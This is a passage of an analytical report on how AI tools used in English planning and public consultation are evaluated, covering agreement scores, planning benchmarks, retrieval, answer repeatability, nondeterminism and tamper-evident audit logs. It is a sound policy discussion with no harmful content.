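The largest British test of AI on public comments comes from welfare policy. Consult, another tool from the Incubator for AI, finds common themes in the responses to a government consultation. After officials approve the list of themes, Consult uses a language model to assign themes to each response. The Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested this assignment step on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits and employment support.

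The test covered 17 questions. Its 125 reviewers saw the themes Consult had assigned to each response and could add or remove themes. In one phase, two reviewers separately checked each of 17,000 responses. In the next, one reviewer checked each of 70,738 responses. The single reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, with an average F1 score of 0.816. The pairs of reviewers agreed exactly with each other on 65% of responses, with an F1 score of 0.710. The Incubator concluded that Consult's choices matched people's choices more closely than people's choices matched each other.

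That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the reviewers edited Consult's output instead of starting from a blank form. Two people who correct the same draft will often differ more from each other than either does from the draft. For example, the tool might tag a comment on a local plan with "traffic" and "flooding". One reviewer adds "schools", and another removes "flooding". The tool's F1 score is 0.80 against the first reviewer and 0.67 against the second, but the reviewers score only 0.50 against each other. The tool therefore scores above the human baseline even though both reviewers thought its tags were wrong. The design does rule out a tool that makes glaring mistakes, since both reviewers would correct those in the same way, but it can't show that people working alone would have chosen the same themes.

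The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. If the later list was clearer, agreement would rise for reasons unrelated to the tool. When pairs of reviewers checked responses from an organised campaign, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers themselves. When single reviewers checked the campaign responses, it scored about 0.86. The Incubator for AI treated this as encouraging, but so large a change between phases suggests that the score depends heavily on how the review is organised.

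Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so most of their corrections were for themes Consult had missed. The omissions made little difference to the ranking of the common themes, which moved by half a place on average. But the ranking excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, so it can't show whether Consult would catch a point raised in only one letter, which can decide a planning case. The Incubator also checked for bias and found almost the same scores for people who reported a disability (0.819) and people who reported none (0.815).

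PlanAI, the tool for local plan consultations, has had a smaller test that is closer to planners' work. Its language model was trained on 15 years of Cambridge's consultation data, according to MHCLG's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026). In its first trial, PlanAI cut the time needed to analyse responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. The ministry then tried it in Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Tameside and the Liverpool City Region, whose comments were not in the training data. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90% across these areas.

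So most of the speed carried over, but the quality is harder to judge. Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 people, found that PlanAI attached some comments to the wrong policies, particularly where policies overlapped. Some of the tool's reports at first did not distinguish issues that many people had raised from issues that few had. MHCLG published no score for agreement with human analysts, so outsiders cannot tell how common such errors were. The ministry warned that the headline saving covers one step of a longer process. Some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool until the results were usable. In Greater Cambridge's latest local plan consultation, officers also had to analyse about 5% of the responses by hand, because those respondents had opted out of AI summaries.

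### Language models on planners' exam questions

In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to test professional judgement, which goes beyond knowing policy and sorting comments. They wrote 405 scenarios based on Chinese and American planners' exams and university courses, and gave 25 language models a Chinese and an American version of them. The scenarios cover planning theory, related disciplines, governance and practice, at five levels adapted from a standard classification of learning.

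| Level | What the model had to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the one correct statement | 89.6% |
| Understand | Pick every correct statement from a list | 55.3% |
| Apply | Work through a planning scenario | 76.2% |
| Analyze | Decide whether a claim about planning is valid | 81.8% |
| Evaluate | Supply the technical term that fits a description | 37.9% |

Deng and colleagues were struck that models did better at analysis than at understanding, and took this to mean that simple-looking planning knowledge is tied to particular laws and places. The difference may instead come from the question types, shown in the middle column. Each level had its own type, and some types are easier for anyone. A model that guesses will be right about half the time when judging whether a claim is valid, but seldom when it has to find every correct statement in a list. The researchers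 report that the pattern remained after they adjusted for experts' ratings of the questions' difficulty, but this adjustment can't fully separate the effect of level from that of question type, because the two always changed together.

The lowest score, at the level that is supposed to test judgement, has a similar problem. One question at that level describes a city with several centres, and the correct answer is the name of the theory, "multiple nuclei model". Recalling that name has little to do with the judgement needed to decide whether a dormer spoils a street.

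The study's account of how models fail is more useful to a planning office. When a scenario set two legitimate aims against each other, such as protecting a neighbourhood and allowing affordable homes, models tended to list every consideration without choosing between the aims. According to Faculty's *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system*, PlanAssist recommends that the officer accept, accept with conditions or decline, so it has to choose. A model that tends to avoid choosing can be made to choose, but the benchmark gives no reason to think it would weigh the two aims well.

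The researchers also warn of "regulatory hallucination", in which a model confidently describes rules that don't exist. On governance, models scored an average of 93.3% when recalling a rule but 76.3% when applying one. In the study's main example, however, a small model wrongly marked a general statement about Chinese towns as true but did not invent a rule.

Models from American companies scored 13.6 percentage points higher on the American version than on the Chinese one, while Chinese models did about equally well on both. Deng and colleagues attribute this to training data, which is plausible in general but doubtful for the most extreme case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It averaged 91.1% on the American version and 47.2% on the Chinese, and got only 40.7% on the easiest Chinese questions, where a tiny Chinese model scored 95.1%. A fault in collecting or marking its answers seems at least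 as likely an explanation. Neither version covers England, so a council can't assume that a model's results would carry over to English planning law.

The absolute scores are a poor guide to current tools. Of the 25 models, 22 were open models, most small enough to run on a single good computer, and the other three were cheaper versions of commercial models. The researchers chose them partly because agencies with strict data rules might run such models themselves, and they acknowledge that leading models would probably do better. Models have also improved a great deal since. The results table has no row for human planners, so nobody can tell whether a typical officer would score higher than 76% at applying knowledge.

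### Environmental reviews and the choice of sources

*RAG vs. Long Context*, a 2024 study by Hung Phan and colleagues, tested models on material closer to an officer's daily reading. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which built PermitAI, took part. The researchers put questions drawn from US federal environmental impact statements to three leading models of the time, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-4. The models answered with no document, with a long document, or with only the passages that a search had retrieved. All three were more accurate with retrieved passages than with long documents, and they did better on closed questions than on ones that needed problem-solving.

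This result supports how most planning tools work, although today's models handle long documents much better than those of 2024. The test measures reading, so it doesn't show whether PermitAI helps staff finish a review sooner or notice a species they would otherwise have missed.

Retrieval also helps only if the store contains the right documents. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, compared two ways of supplying them for Evrópuvefur, an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. The service was preparing to reopen before a referendum in August 2026. They generated 287 questions and had the system answer each one twice, once from about 670 articles written by experts and approved by editors, and once from the open web. Five experts then reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged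 any cited source they thought unfit.

The experts flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed (35%), nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the approved articles, which dated from 2011 to 2013, far less often and only for being out of date. When these articles didn't cover a question, the model returned a message saying so instead of an answer, whereas the web search nearly always returned results.

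A council is in a better position than the Icelandic service because its adopted policies are a limited, known set of documents. It can load them all and avoid most of the gaps, but somebody must then remove each policy when the council replaces it. An officer who instead asks an ordinary chatbot with web search will probably get an up-to-date answer, but it may rest on another council's guidance or a builder's blog.

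Einarsson and colleagues gave the model a list of trusted websites to prefer, but the share of citations from those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. A council that wants its assistant to use only adopted policy should therefore restrict what the software can search, rather than rely on instructions to the model. Neither how well an answer read nor how closely it fitted the question indicated whether its sources were sound, so an officer has to open the sources to check.

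The study is a limited guide to planning because a referendum attracts more unreliable writing than rear extensions do, there is less good material in Icelandic than in English, and the questions came from a model rather than the public. But experts checked the content of the answers, whereas the published PlanAssist figure isn't based on such a check.

### What nobody has published yet

The most important missing number is the rate of wrong approvals, meaning cases in which PlanAssist supports an extension that the council should refuse. The alpha was probably too small to measure it. Councils refuse about 15,000 householder applications a year, an average of 48 for each planning authority. Three average councils would refuse about 60 between May and September, even if officers ran every application through the tool. The 15 councils in the beta should refuse around 700 in a year. If PlanAssist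 caught 70% of those, the margin of error would be only three or four percentage points either way, so the beta is large enough to measure the rate if the ministry chooses to.

Evaluations should also check the conditions a tool recommends. PlanAssist can correctly recommend acceptance with conditions but leave out the condition that protects the neighbour, such as obscured glass in a side window. Comparing only the tool's decision with the council's would not reveal that omission.

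Appeals could provide an independent check on refusals, but they are slow. A householder has 12 weeks to appeal and the Planning Inspectorate then takes months, so few cases from the alpha can have finished. Appeals will also never reveal wrong approvals, because in England a neighbour can't appeal against a grant of permission. To find those, the ministry would need experienced officers to reassess a sample of approved cases without seeing the tool's draft.

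Averages can hide poor results in unusual cases. A tool could do very well on ordinary rear extensions and badly on listed cottages, sloping sites or homes adapted for a disabled relative, and its overall score would barely change because such cases are rare. Averages can also hide differences between neighbourhoods. Maps of rural areas are already harder for Extract to place, so its errors are unlikely to be evenly spread, and any later tool that relies on its data could have the same problem. No published results for PlanAssist compare its recommendations across richer and poorer areas, or show how a street changes when the same software assesses every extension on it.

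The developers reply that all this is for later phases. MHCLG Digital described the alpha as a test of whether the prototype "genuinely delivers value for planning officers", expected the tool to change significantly, and said any wider roll-out would depend on the evidence. This is partly reasonable, because an error rate for a prototype that its developers are about to rewrite would soon be out of date, and a small trial should start by finding out whether officers can use the tool at all.

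The government published a figure for time saved, even though it goes out of date as quickly as an accuracy figure would. Officials could also have checked accuracy easily by running each new version on the 60 past cases with known outcomes that they already had from the tender. The timetable now leaves little room for delay. According to Urbanist Architecture, the government intends to offer PlanAssist to every council in England by the end of 2027, subject to further testing. A 12-month beta that began with the October announcement would finish only about two months before that deadline, and appeals from its last cases would still be undecided.

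## Will the same application get the same answer twice?

Most accuracy tests run each case once. If an AI assistant recommended approving a couple's home extension in the morning and refusing it in the afternoon, its score on that case would depend on which run the tester recorded. The couple's chance of approval might also depend on when the planning officer used the assistant.

### Four meanings of "the same answer"

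Suppose an officer submits the couple's application twice and changes nothing in between. Someone who asks for the same answer could mean any of these:

| Standard | What would meet it | Does a planning decision need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every character of the two drafts matches | No, though it helps an auditor |
| Identical recommendation | Both drafts recommend approval, or both recommend refusal, with the same conditions | Yes |
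| Equivalent reasons | Both drafts rely on the same policies and facts and settle the neighbour's objection in the same way, in whatever words | Yes |
| Stable error rate | Over many applications, the tool makes the same share of mistakes each time | Yes, but it isn't enough for any one household |

The recommendation and the reasons both matter, because the council must treat like cases alike or explain why it hasn't, and the couple would have to answer its reasons on appeal. A refusal based on the neighbour's light is a different decision from one based on the shape of the roof, because the couple would have to redraw a different part of the house.

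Officers word the same judgement differently every week without harm. Identical text is still useful for checking. If the software always produces the same draft from the same inputs, an auditor who reruns a case and gets a different draft knows that somebody has changed the inputs or the software.

A stable error rate helps the ministry decide whether the tool is fit to use, but it doesn't guarantee that the same application will get the same answer twice. A tool could wrongly oppose 3% of acceptable extensions every month, with the 3% determined by chance.

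An officer can overrule an odd draft. But the officer normally sees only one draft, and nothing in it shows that nine other runs would have reached the opposite conclusion.

### Repeat tests on official assessments

Nobody appears to have published a repeat test on planning applications. The closest equivalent is Suzuki (2026), *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, in which models read public documents about blood glucose meters and judged whether they met a requirement from official guidance. Each model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence. A planning assistant does a similar task when it checks an application against a policy.

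Suzuki sent 70 of these requests to 14 commercial services (seven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each reached by two routes). Each service received every request, unchanged, five times a day on two consecutive days. Twelve of the 14 services changed their answer to at least one request. The least consistent service changed its answer to 18 of the 70 requests within a single day.

The cited evidence changed more often than the answers. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's own service, changed its answer on 11 requests in a day but cited different passages on 23. One of those requests asked whether a study had used at least two meters and taken at least ten measurements on each. One run answered "Satisfied", another "Not satisfied" and the other three "Cannot determine". The two runs that gave a definite answer had quoted different studies from the same document. A test that compared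 only recommendations would have missed about half the requests on which the evidence changed.

Suzuki measured repeatability but not accuracy. He works for the company that built a repeatable system tested alongside the commercial ones. It's also unclear whether these documents are harder to assess than an application for a rear extension. Still, the test used recent models on a realistic administrative task, and most of them didn't give the same answer each time.

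Older models did worse on harder questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models to decide 500 disputes on which American appeal judges had split, putting each question to each model 20 times. Claude 3.5 gave both possible answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Those models are long out of date, but one finding bears directly on planning. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only a different weighing of the arguments. An officer who reads one well-argued draft therefore can't tell whether the next run would have argued the opposite equally well.

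Explanations also seem to vary more than descriptions. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 44 questions about the same research paper eight times. The average similarity between its answers, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.66 overall and 0.75 for questions only about the paper's data and sources. A planning assistant may therefore describe a site more consistently than it explains why the extension would harm the street.

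### Why the answer changes

Some of the variation is deliberate, since the software draws each piece of text at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely piece, which should make every run the same. Many current services don't offer this. Of the 14 in Suzuki's study, eight rejected a temperature of zero, and Google's four accepted the setting but ignored it, according to Google's documentation.

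Even at zero, the probabilities themselves can shift, because computers round when they add. An ordinary 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits. These two sums are equal on paper, but a computer gives different results:

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ = 0

In the lower sum, the computer first has to store −10²⁰ + 1. The numbers it can store near there are more than 16,000 apart, so it rounds the result back to −10²⁰ and the 1 disappears. A language model adds up very many numbers for each piece of text, usually at lower precision than this, and adding them in a different order gives slightly different probabilities.

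The order changes mostly because of other people's requests. To save time, a server processes several requests together as a batch, and it divides up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Horace He's September 2025 post for Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, identified this as the main reason models give varying answers at a temperature of zero. The couple's draft could therefore depend on how many other people were using the same server at that moment. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems, or 2.5%.

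A tiny shift in probability matters only where two pieces of text are almost equally likely. There, one run might write that the extension "would harm" the neighbour's outlook and another that it "would not", and each continues from what it has written. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors also change the answers. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, so an early difference can grow over more text.

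People also change the inputs, sometimes without realising how much this affects the result. In *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, Mushkani (2026) gave a model 50 short cases about competing uses of street space, at a temperature of zero. With an instruction from a single author, the model recommended a compromise in 24% of cases. With instructions from a collection written by community groups, it did so in 48% to 52%. This was a small pilot with one model, but a supplier that rewords its instructions for weighing harm against benefit could shift recommendations in the same way for every council it supplies.

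Updating the document store has a similar effect. Some of that change is proper, since a new policy on rear extensions should alter the recommendation. But PlanAssist must also search past decisions for precedents, and adding cases to that store can unintentionally change recommendations on borderline applications. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested this with 65 borderline requests for things like refunds and warranty repairs. They showed a model each request beside three similar past cases, and changed only the recorded outcomes of those cases from denial to approval. The approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose by 39 percentage points. Telling the model not to rely on recorded decisions reduced the effect to 29 points.

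The largest Claude and GPT models in the test did not follow the recorded outcomes of past cases, but they did react to the facts of those cases. A borderline request looked weaker next to requests that clearly deserved approval, and the models approved it less often. If planning works the same way, the couple's chances could fall because the search happened to return three very modest extensions nearby.

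Finally, the model itself may change. Providers update and retire models, and PlanAssist is designed to switch to another provider's model when the usual one fails. A model can also behave differently under the same name. In Suzuki's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same answer to each request in all five runs on a given day, but its answers to one or two requests changed between the first day and the second. A council that tested it on only one day would have missed this change.

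### One question, a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab's experiment shows how much variation rounding and batching can cause without deliberate randomness. The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 pieces of text. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

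Both are true, so at that point the texts failed only the strictest standard, which is identical wording. In a planning report, the equivalent might be "modest" in one draft and "limited" in another. But drafts that first differ by a harmless word can diverge further with every sentence.

The company then replaced the calculations that depended on batch size with versions that always add numbers in the same order. All 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new method and 42 after some improvement.

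Other developers adopted the idea. SGLang, a widely used program for running models, had its own repeatable mode within two weeks, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. According to *Vosti* (2026), the rival program vLLM later got one too, and DeepSeek built the method into the training of its V4 model.

Much of the later work has been about speed. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could cut the output of a whole batch by 56%. In *CoRun* (2026), one basic operation ran up to 36 times slower in its repeatable form. Xin and colleagues found that the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time for each piece of text. In November 2026, they reduced this to between 1.04 and 1.17 times.

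The existing modes are also less complete than their names suggest. *Vosti* reports that both still produced mismatches when its developers varied how the server divided the work. Suzuki saw the same in a vLLM-based system, where six to eight of 776 answers changed with one setting altered and several requests running at once.

### Right once, or right every time

Repeating questions also shows how much a high average score can overstate a model's reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four closely related ones, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues calculated that the same five would be right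 on all 16 tries at a group, four for each question, an average of 85.8% of the time.

Small gaps between models widened when every try had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on this stricter measure.

If mistakes were spread randomly across tries, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 tries right in only 61% of groups (0.97¹⁶). The leading models did better because their mistakes were concentrated in fewer groups. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Running a model several times would reveal only the second kind of error.

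These percentages don't apply to planning, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Models may well make the same kind of mistake in planning, though, since visual errors, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers, and reading a site plan requires the same skills. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with sums.

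### What an 18% disagreement means over a year

If the tool recommends approving a borderline extension in 90% of runs and refusing it in the rest, two runs will disagree 18% of the time. The first can recommend approval and the second refusal (0.9 × 0.1 = 9%), or the reverse (another 9%). The disagreement rate peaks at 50%, when the tool recommends approval in half its runs.

If the tool assessed all 151,900 householder applications that English councils decide in a year, and 10% were borderline in this sense, a second run would reverse the recommendation in about 2,700 of the 15,190 borderline applications. This assumes that the rest get the same recommendation every time. The number of reversals would be about 1,400 if 5% were borderline, and about 5,500 if 20% were.

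The 10% is a guess, and only repeat runs on real applications could replace it with a measured figure. The reversals would probably be concentrated in close cases, though. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev judged whether written answers met set criteria, in five passes. In one version of the test, 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once, and every change was in a case where the model's average probability of "met" was between 40% and 60%.

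A total of 2,700 reversals a year across more than 300 councils is about nine per council. Officers would probably not notice them, because they have little reason to run the same application twice.

A council could measure this by running each test case several times and counting how many pairs of runs agree, as *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) does for a different task. If five runs produce four approvals and one refusal, six of the ten pairs agree, so the agreement is 60%. Five runs are too few to prove that any one case is stable, because the extension that the tool supports 90% of the time would still get five matching recommendations in 59% of five-run tests (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵).

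Tools that rank cases need a different check. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) consider models that rank people for scarce help such as housing. They count circles, in which the model places A above B, B above C and C above A. A planning team that used a model to decide which applications to take first could also count these circles, without knowing the right order.

### The remedies and what they cost

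The simplest remedy is to keep using one dated version of a model until somebody has tested its replacement on the same cases. Testing takes staff time, and the council has to wait for improvements. This approach also works only as long as the provider keeps the old version available, which may be only months. Running an open model on the council's or ministry's own servers avoids that deadline, but somebody has to pay for and maintain them.

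Fixing a model's settings is easy but does not guarantee the same answer each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model in Suzuki's test that ran at a temperature of zero without reasoning, and through Anthropic's service it still changed its answer on four of the 70 requests in a day. With reasoning reduced, answers changed on more requests in seven of the eight services that allowed it. The instructions need to be held constant as well. Mushkani proposes that public bodies keep them in a shared store with numbered versions and a record of every change. This would slow down small edits but would stop one person from quietly altering how a tool weighs a neighbour's access to light.

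Fixed-order calculation removes the effect of batching. Suzuki found that it added 18% to the running time, so a draft that took one minute would take about 70 seconds. At the worst slowdown Xin and colleagues measured, it would take around ten minutes. A planning office has eight weeks to make a decision, so speed is a poor reason to reject this method. Access is the bigger obstacle, because the method has to run on the server and none of the 14 commercial services Suzuki tested gave identical output throughout.

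The rest of the system has to be repeatable too. Suzuki's own system kept every stage fixed, from reading scanned pages to searching the documents and writing the assessment. It reproduced all 776 assessments exactly after interruptions, on another day and on another machine with the same type of processor. On a different type of processor, 34 of the 776 answers changed. A council that wanted to repeat an assessment years later might therefore need the same type of processor as well as the same model.

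The best way to get consistent answers about measurable limits, such as the depth of an extension, is to use a rule-based checker instead of a language model. Language models are also more consistent when the answer follows from recorded data. In *EarthRecord* (2026), six leading models answered three rounds of questions about changes in land use. They gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 13.7% of mapping questions, but on only 4.6% of those they could compute from recorded variables. Coded rules are cheap to run, but somebody has to write them for each council's policies and keep them up to date. They also can't judge whether an extension would spoil a neighbour's outlook.

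For those judgements, the tool can run several times and send any disagreement to the officer. If 90% of runs would support the extension, a set of five will contain a disagreement 41% of the time, rising to 94% if runs are evenly divided. The method therefore finds most of the closest cases but misses many that are slightly less close.

A supplier might prefer to run the tool five times and show the officer only the majority recommendation. The results would look much steadier. If the tool gives the same recommendation in 90% of runs, two such majorities would disagree less than 2% of the time. But the officer would lose the most useful information, which is whether the case was close. The officer should see how the runs split and a draft for each recommendation.

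Repeated runs multiply the computing bill, but the bill is small. Suzuki's 9,800 main requests, many of them containing long documents, cost no more than about 13 cents each. At that price, five runs for each of the 151,900 householder applications would cost about $100,000 a year. Drawings might raise the price, and a tool that made several requests for each draft would multiply it, but the total would probably still be small beside a contract worth up to £10 million. The greater burden is on officers' time, because someone has to read a second draft whenever the runs give different answers.

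### Officers differ too

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that people are inconsistent too. In an experiment by Klerman and Spamann, 61 American federal judges decided which state's law applied to an invented car accident, and chose the legally correct one only 52% of the time. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same case to GPT-5, which chose correctly every time. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines real decisions on whether to release defendants on a personal bond. Most judges decided similar cases the same way only 60% to 80% of the time, and the outcome depended heavily on which judge a defendant got.

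Neither study involves planning officers, and "similar" cases may differ in ways the data don't record. Posner and Saran also warn that some of the judges who departed from the expected answer may have been using discretion the law gave them. Planning law leaves much to the officer's judgement, so a tool's perfect score on a question with one right answer is weak evidence of how well it would judge a dormer application. Even so, the objection is reason enough not to demand perfect consistency from a tool before a council may use it, and it is more sensible to compare the tool with the council's current officers.

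It doesn't excuse random reversals, however. If an officer treats two similar extensions differently, the couple's agent can ask why, and there may be a good reason, such as a higher garden next door. But there can be no such reason when two runs on identical inputs differ.

Critics of shared tools have the opposite worry, that a tool used everywhere would repeat one mistake everywhere. Suppose side-facing dormers appear in 2% of householder applications and the tool misjudges them. It would get about 3,000 applications a year wrong, all in the same direction. An officer who made the same mistake and handled 150 householder cases a year would get three wrong. If every officer misjudged a different feature that was just as common, the national total would be about the same, but the errors would be scattered and a colleague or an inspector would be more likely to disagree with them. A shared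 error looks like settled practice, and it may also reinforce itself, because the tool's wrong outcomes would join the past decisions that it searches. When Yao and colleagues reversed the outcomes in a store of cases and used a search to select which ones to show DeepSeek, its decisions moved 25 points towards the false record.

On the other hand, the ministry could correct a shared error for every council in one update, whereas changing the habits of thousands of officers would take years. The danger depends on whether anyone looks for the error, which is a reason for regular central testing on cases with known answers. Leaving the tool inconsistent wouldn't help, because random variation wouldn't correct a mistaken view of dormers.

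### The same wrong answer every time

A repeatable tool can still be wrong if its policy store is out of date. Suppose a council replaces a plan that allowed rear extensions of up to four metres with one that allows three, but nobody removes the old plan from the store. If the search returns the old limit, the tool will support a 3.5-metre extension in the same words on every run, and it will pass every repeat test in this section. A coded rule that still used the old limit would repeat the same error.

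Only a comparison with the adopted plan would catch this mistake. Deng and colleagues advise agencies to set up a structured check for any analysis of regulations that uses AI. When runs disagree, the officer can at least tell that a case is close, but five identical drafts based on the old plan would give no warning and might make the officer more confident.

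## What must be recorded so that a decision can be audited?

An auditor could still trace a draft back to the old four-metre limit a year later if the council had saved the passages that the search returned and the date of the plan they came from. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe an audit trail as a chronological record that reveals tampering and links technical facts, such as the model version, with the human decisions around them. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across software logs, settings files and email threads, and nobody can put it in order afterwards.

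### One application, field by field

Suppose the council approves the couple's extension, the neighbour complains, and an auditor who has never met the officer has to reconstruct the case. The example entries below are invented.

| Field | Example entry | What the auditor could not answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents received | The form, three drawings and the neighbour's letter, with dates, and the depth the software read from the drawings | Did the tool assess the amended drawing or the first one? |
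| Passages retrieved | The ten passages the model received and the ten ranked below them, each with its plan and adoption date | Did the search miss the current policy, or did the model ignore it? |
| Prompt version | Version 14 of the tool's instructions, in full | Had somebody changed how the tool weighs harm to neighbours since the last similar case? |
| Model and settings | The provider, the dated model version, the temperature, and whether this was a reserve model | Did a different model assess the identical extension next door? |
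| Raw output | Every draft the tool produced, before anyone edited it | Did the officer keep asking until the tool gave the answer the officer wanted? |
| Officer's edits | A comparison of the chosen draft with the final report | Who wrote the sentence that decided the case? |
| Sign-off | The officer's name, delegated power and time of signing | Did a person with the legal power decide before the notice went out? |
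| Notice issued | The notice as sent, with its conditions | Did the council send what the officer had signed? |

The retrieved passages are probably the most important thing to record, because they let an auditor distinguish errors that look identical in the draft. If the three-metre policy came eleventh in the ranking, the search needs adjusting. If it came third and the draft omitted it, the fault lies with the model or its instructions. If it is missing from the ranking, perhaps nobody loaded the new plan. PlanAssist's tender calls for a log of "everything" but doesn't make clear whether that includes these passages.

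Raw output is the easiest field to lose because a council has an obvious reason to keep the final report but not the drafts behind it. An officer who dislikes a draft may be able to generate another easily. If the software saves only the last draft, the record will show the officer agreeing with the tool and omit the drafts the officer rejected.

A case record lists the versions in use but not who authorised their use. Ojewale and colleagues would also log approvals, waivers of a normal control, and formal statements that someone has carried out a check. Each entry gives the person responsible, the reason and the scope. For example, the ministry might approve a new model for householder applications after tests on old cases, and a waiver might let one council start using it a fortnight early.

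Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the idea of an audit trail with an invented hospital where an AI assistant drafts visit notes and follow-up tests start to go missing. Investigators would need to know which version of the assistant and which instructions were in use on each date, and how often clinicians had accepted a draft almost unchanged. A planning department would want to know how often its officers did the same. Ojewale and colleagues have built a small open-source program to show that such logging is feasible, but they haven't tried it in a working organisation. They also accept that a log shows the order of events and not their causes. If planning refusals rise the week after a prompt change, somebody still has to find out whether the new prompt caused the rise.

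### A chain of fingerprints

A log is poor evidence if somebody can rewrite it undetected once a complaint arrives. The usual protection is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single letter changes. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's fingerprint from that entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. *VCT* (2026), which applies this method to conversations with language models, credits Schneier and Kelsey with an early audit log of this kind.

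A toy version calculates each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 37, adding the number in the new entry, and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from zero.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes the 4 to a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft applies a depth limit of 4 metres | 0 × 37 + 4 = 4 | 004 | 003 |
| The officer signs at 11:05 | 4 × 37 + 1105 = 1,253 | 253 | 216 |
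| The council issues notice 862 | 253 × 37 + 862 = 10,223 | 223 | 854 |

Suppose someone changes the 4 to a 3 to hide the draft's use of the old limit. An auditor who repeats the sums will get 003 instead of the stored fingerprint, 004, and know that someone has altered the entry. A careful forger would replace all three fingerprints with the ones in the last column. The log would then be consistent again, but it would end in 854 instead of 223, and only someone with an independent copy of the 223 would notice. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, acknowledges that its chain has this weakness against anyone with enough access to rewrite the whole table.

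Real systems commonly use a function called SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 64 characters long. The toy example has only a thousand possible fingerprints, so a forger could quickly find a false entry with a matching fingerprint.

Removing entries from the end of the chain is easier than rewriting it. If someone deletes the notice, the two remaining entries still pass the check. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a system that filters what an AI assistant sees on a shared screen, states that the system's chain would accept a log shortened this way. Ojewale and colleagues say that repeating the calculation confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but that claim is too strong for a simple chain. To detect truncation, the auditor also needs a record of the latest fingerprint kept outside the log.

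It matters who holds that note. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's cloud logging service can check its own logs, but users must trust Amazon as the operator, which doesn't help if their dispute is with Amazon. In a planning dispute, the council is defending its decision and the supplier is defending its software, so neither is an ideal keeper. The council could send each day's last fingerprint to an outside auditor at almost no cost, and the 64 characters would reveal nothing about the couple. *Mandato* (2026) proposes sealing batches of entries with a trusted timestamp, which under EU law can create a legal presumption that they are intact.

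With an outside copy, the chain proves that nobody changed the log after the date of that copy, but not that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the software recorded the wrong model version, the chain will preserve that error. The entry for 11:05 shows that someone using the officer's account signed the report, but not that the officer had read it. If the officer pasted the neighbour's letter into an ordinary chatbot, the log will have no entry for it, and the chain won't show that one is missing.

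### A common database for a council's tools

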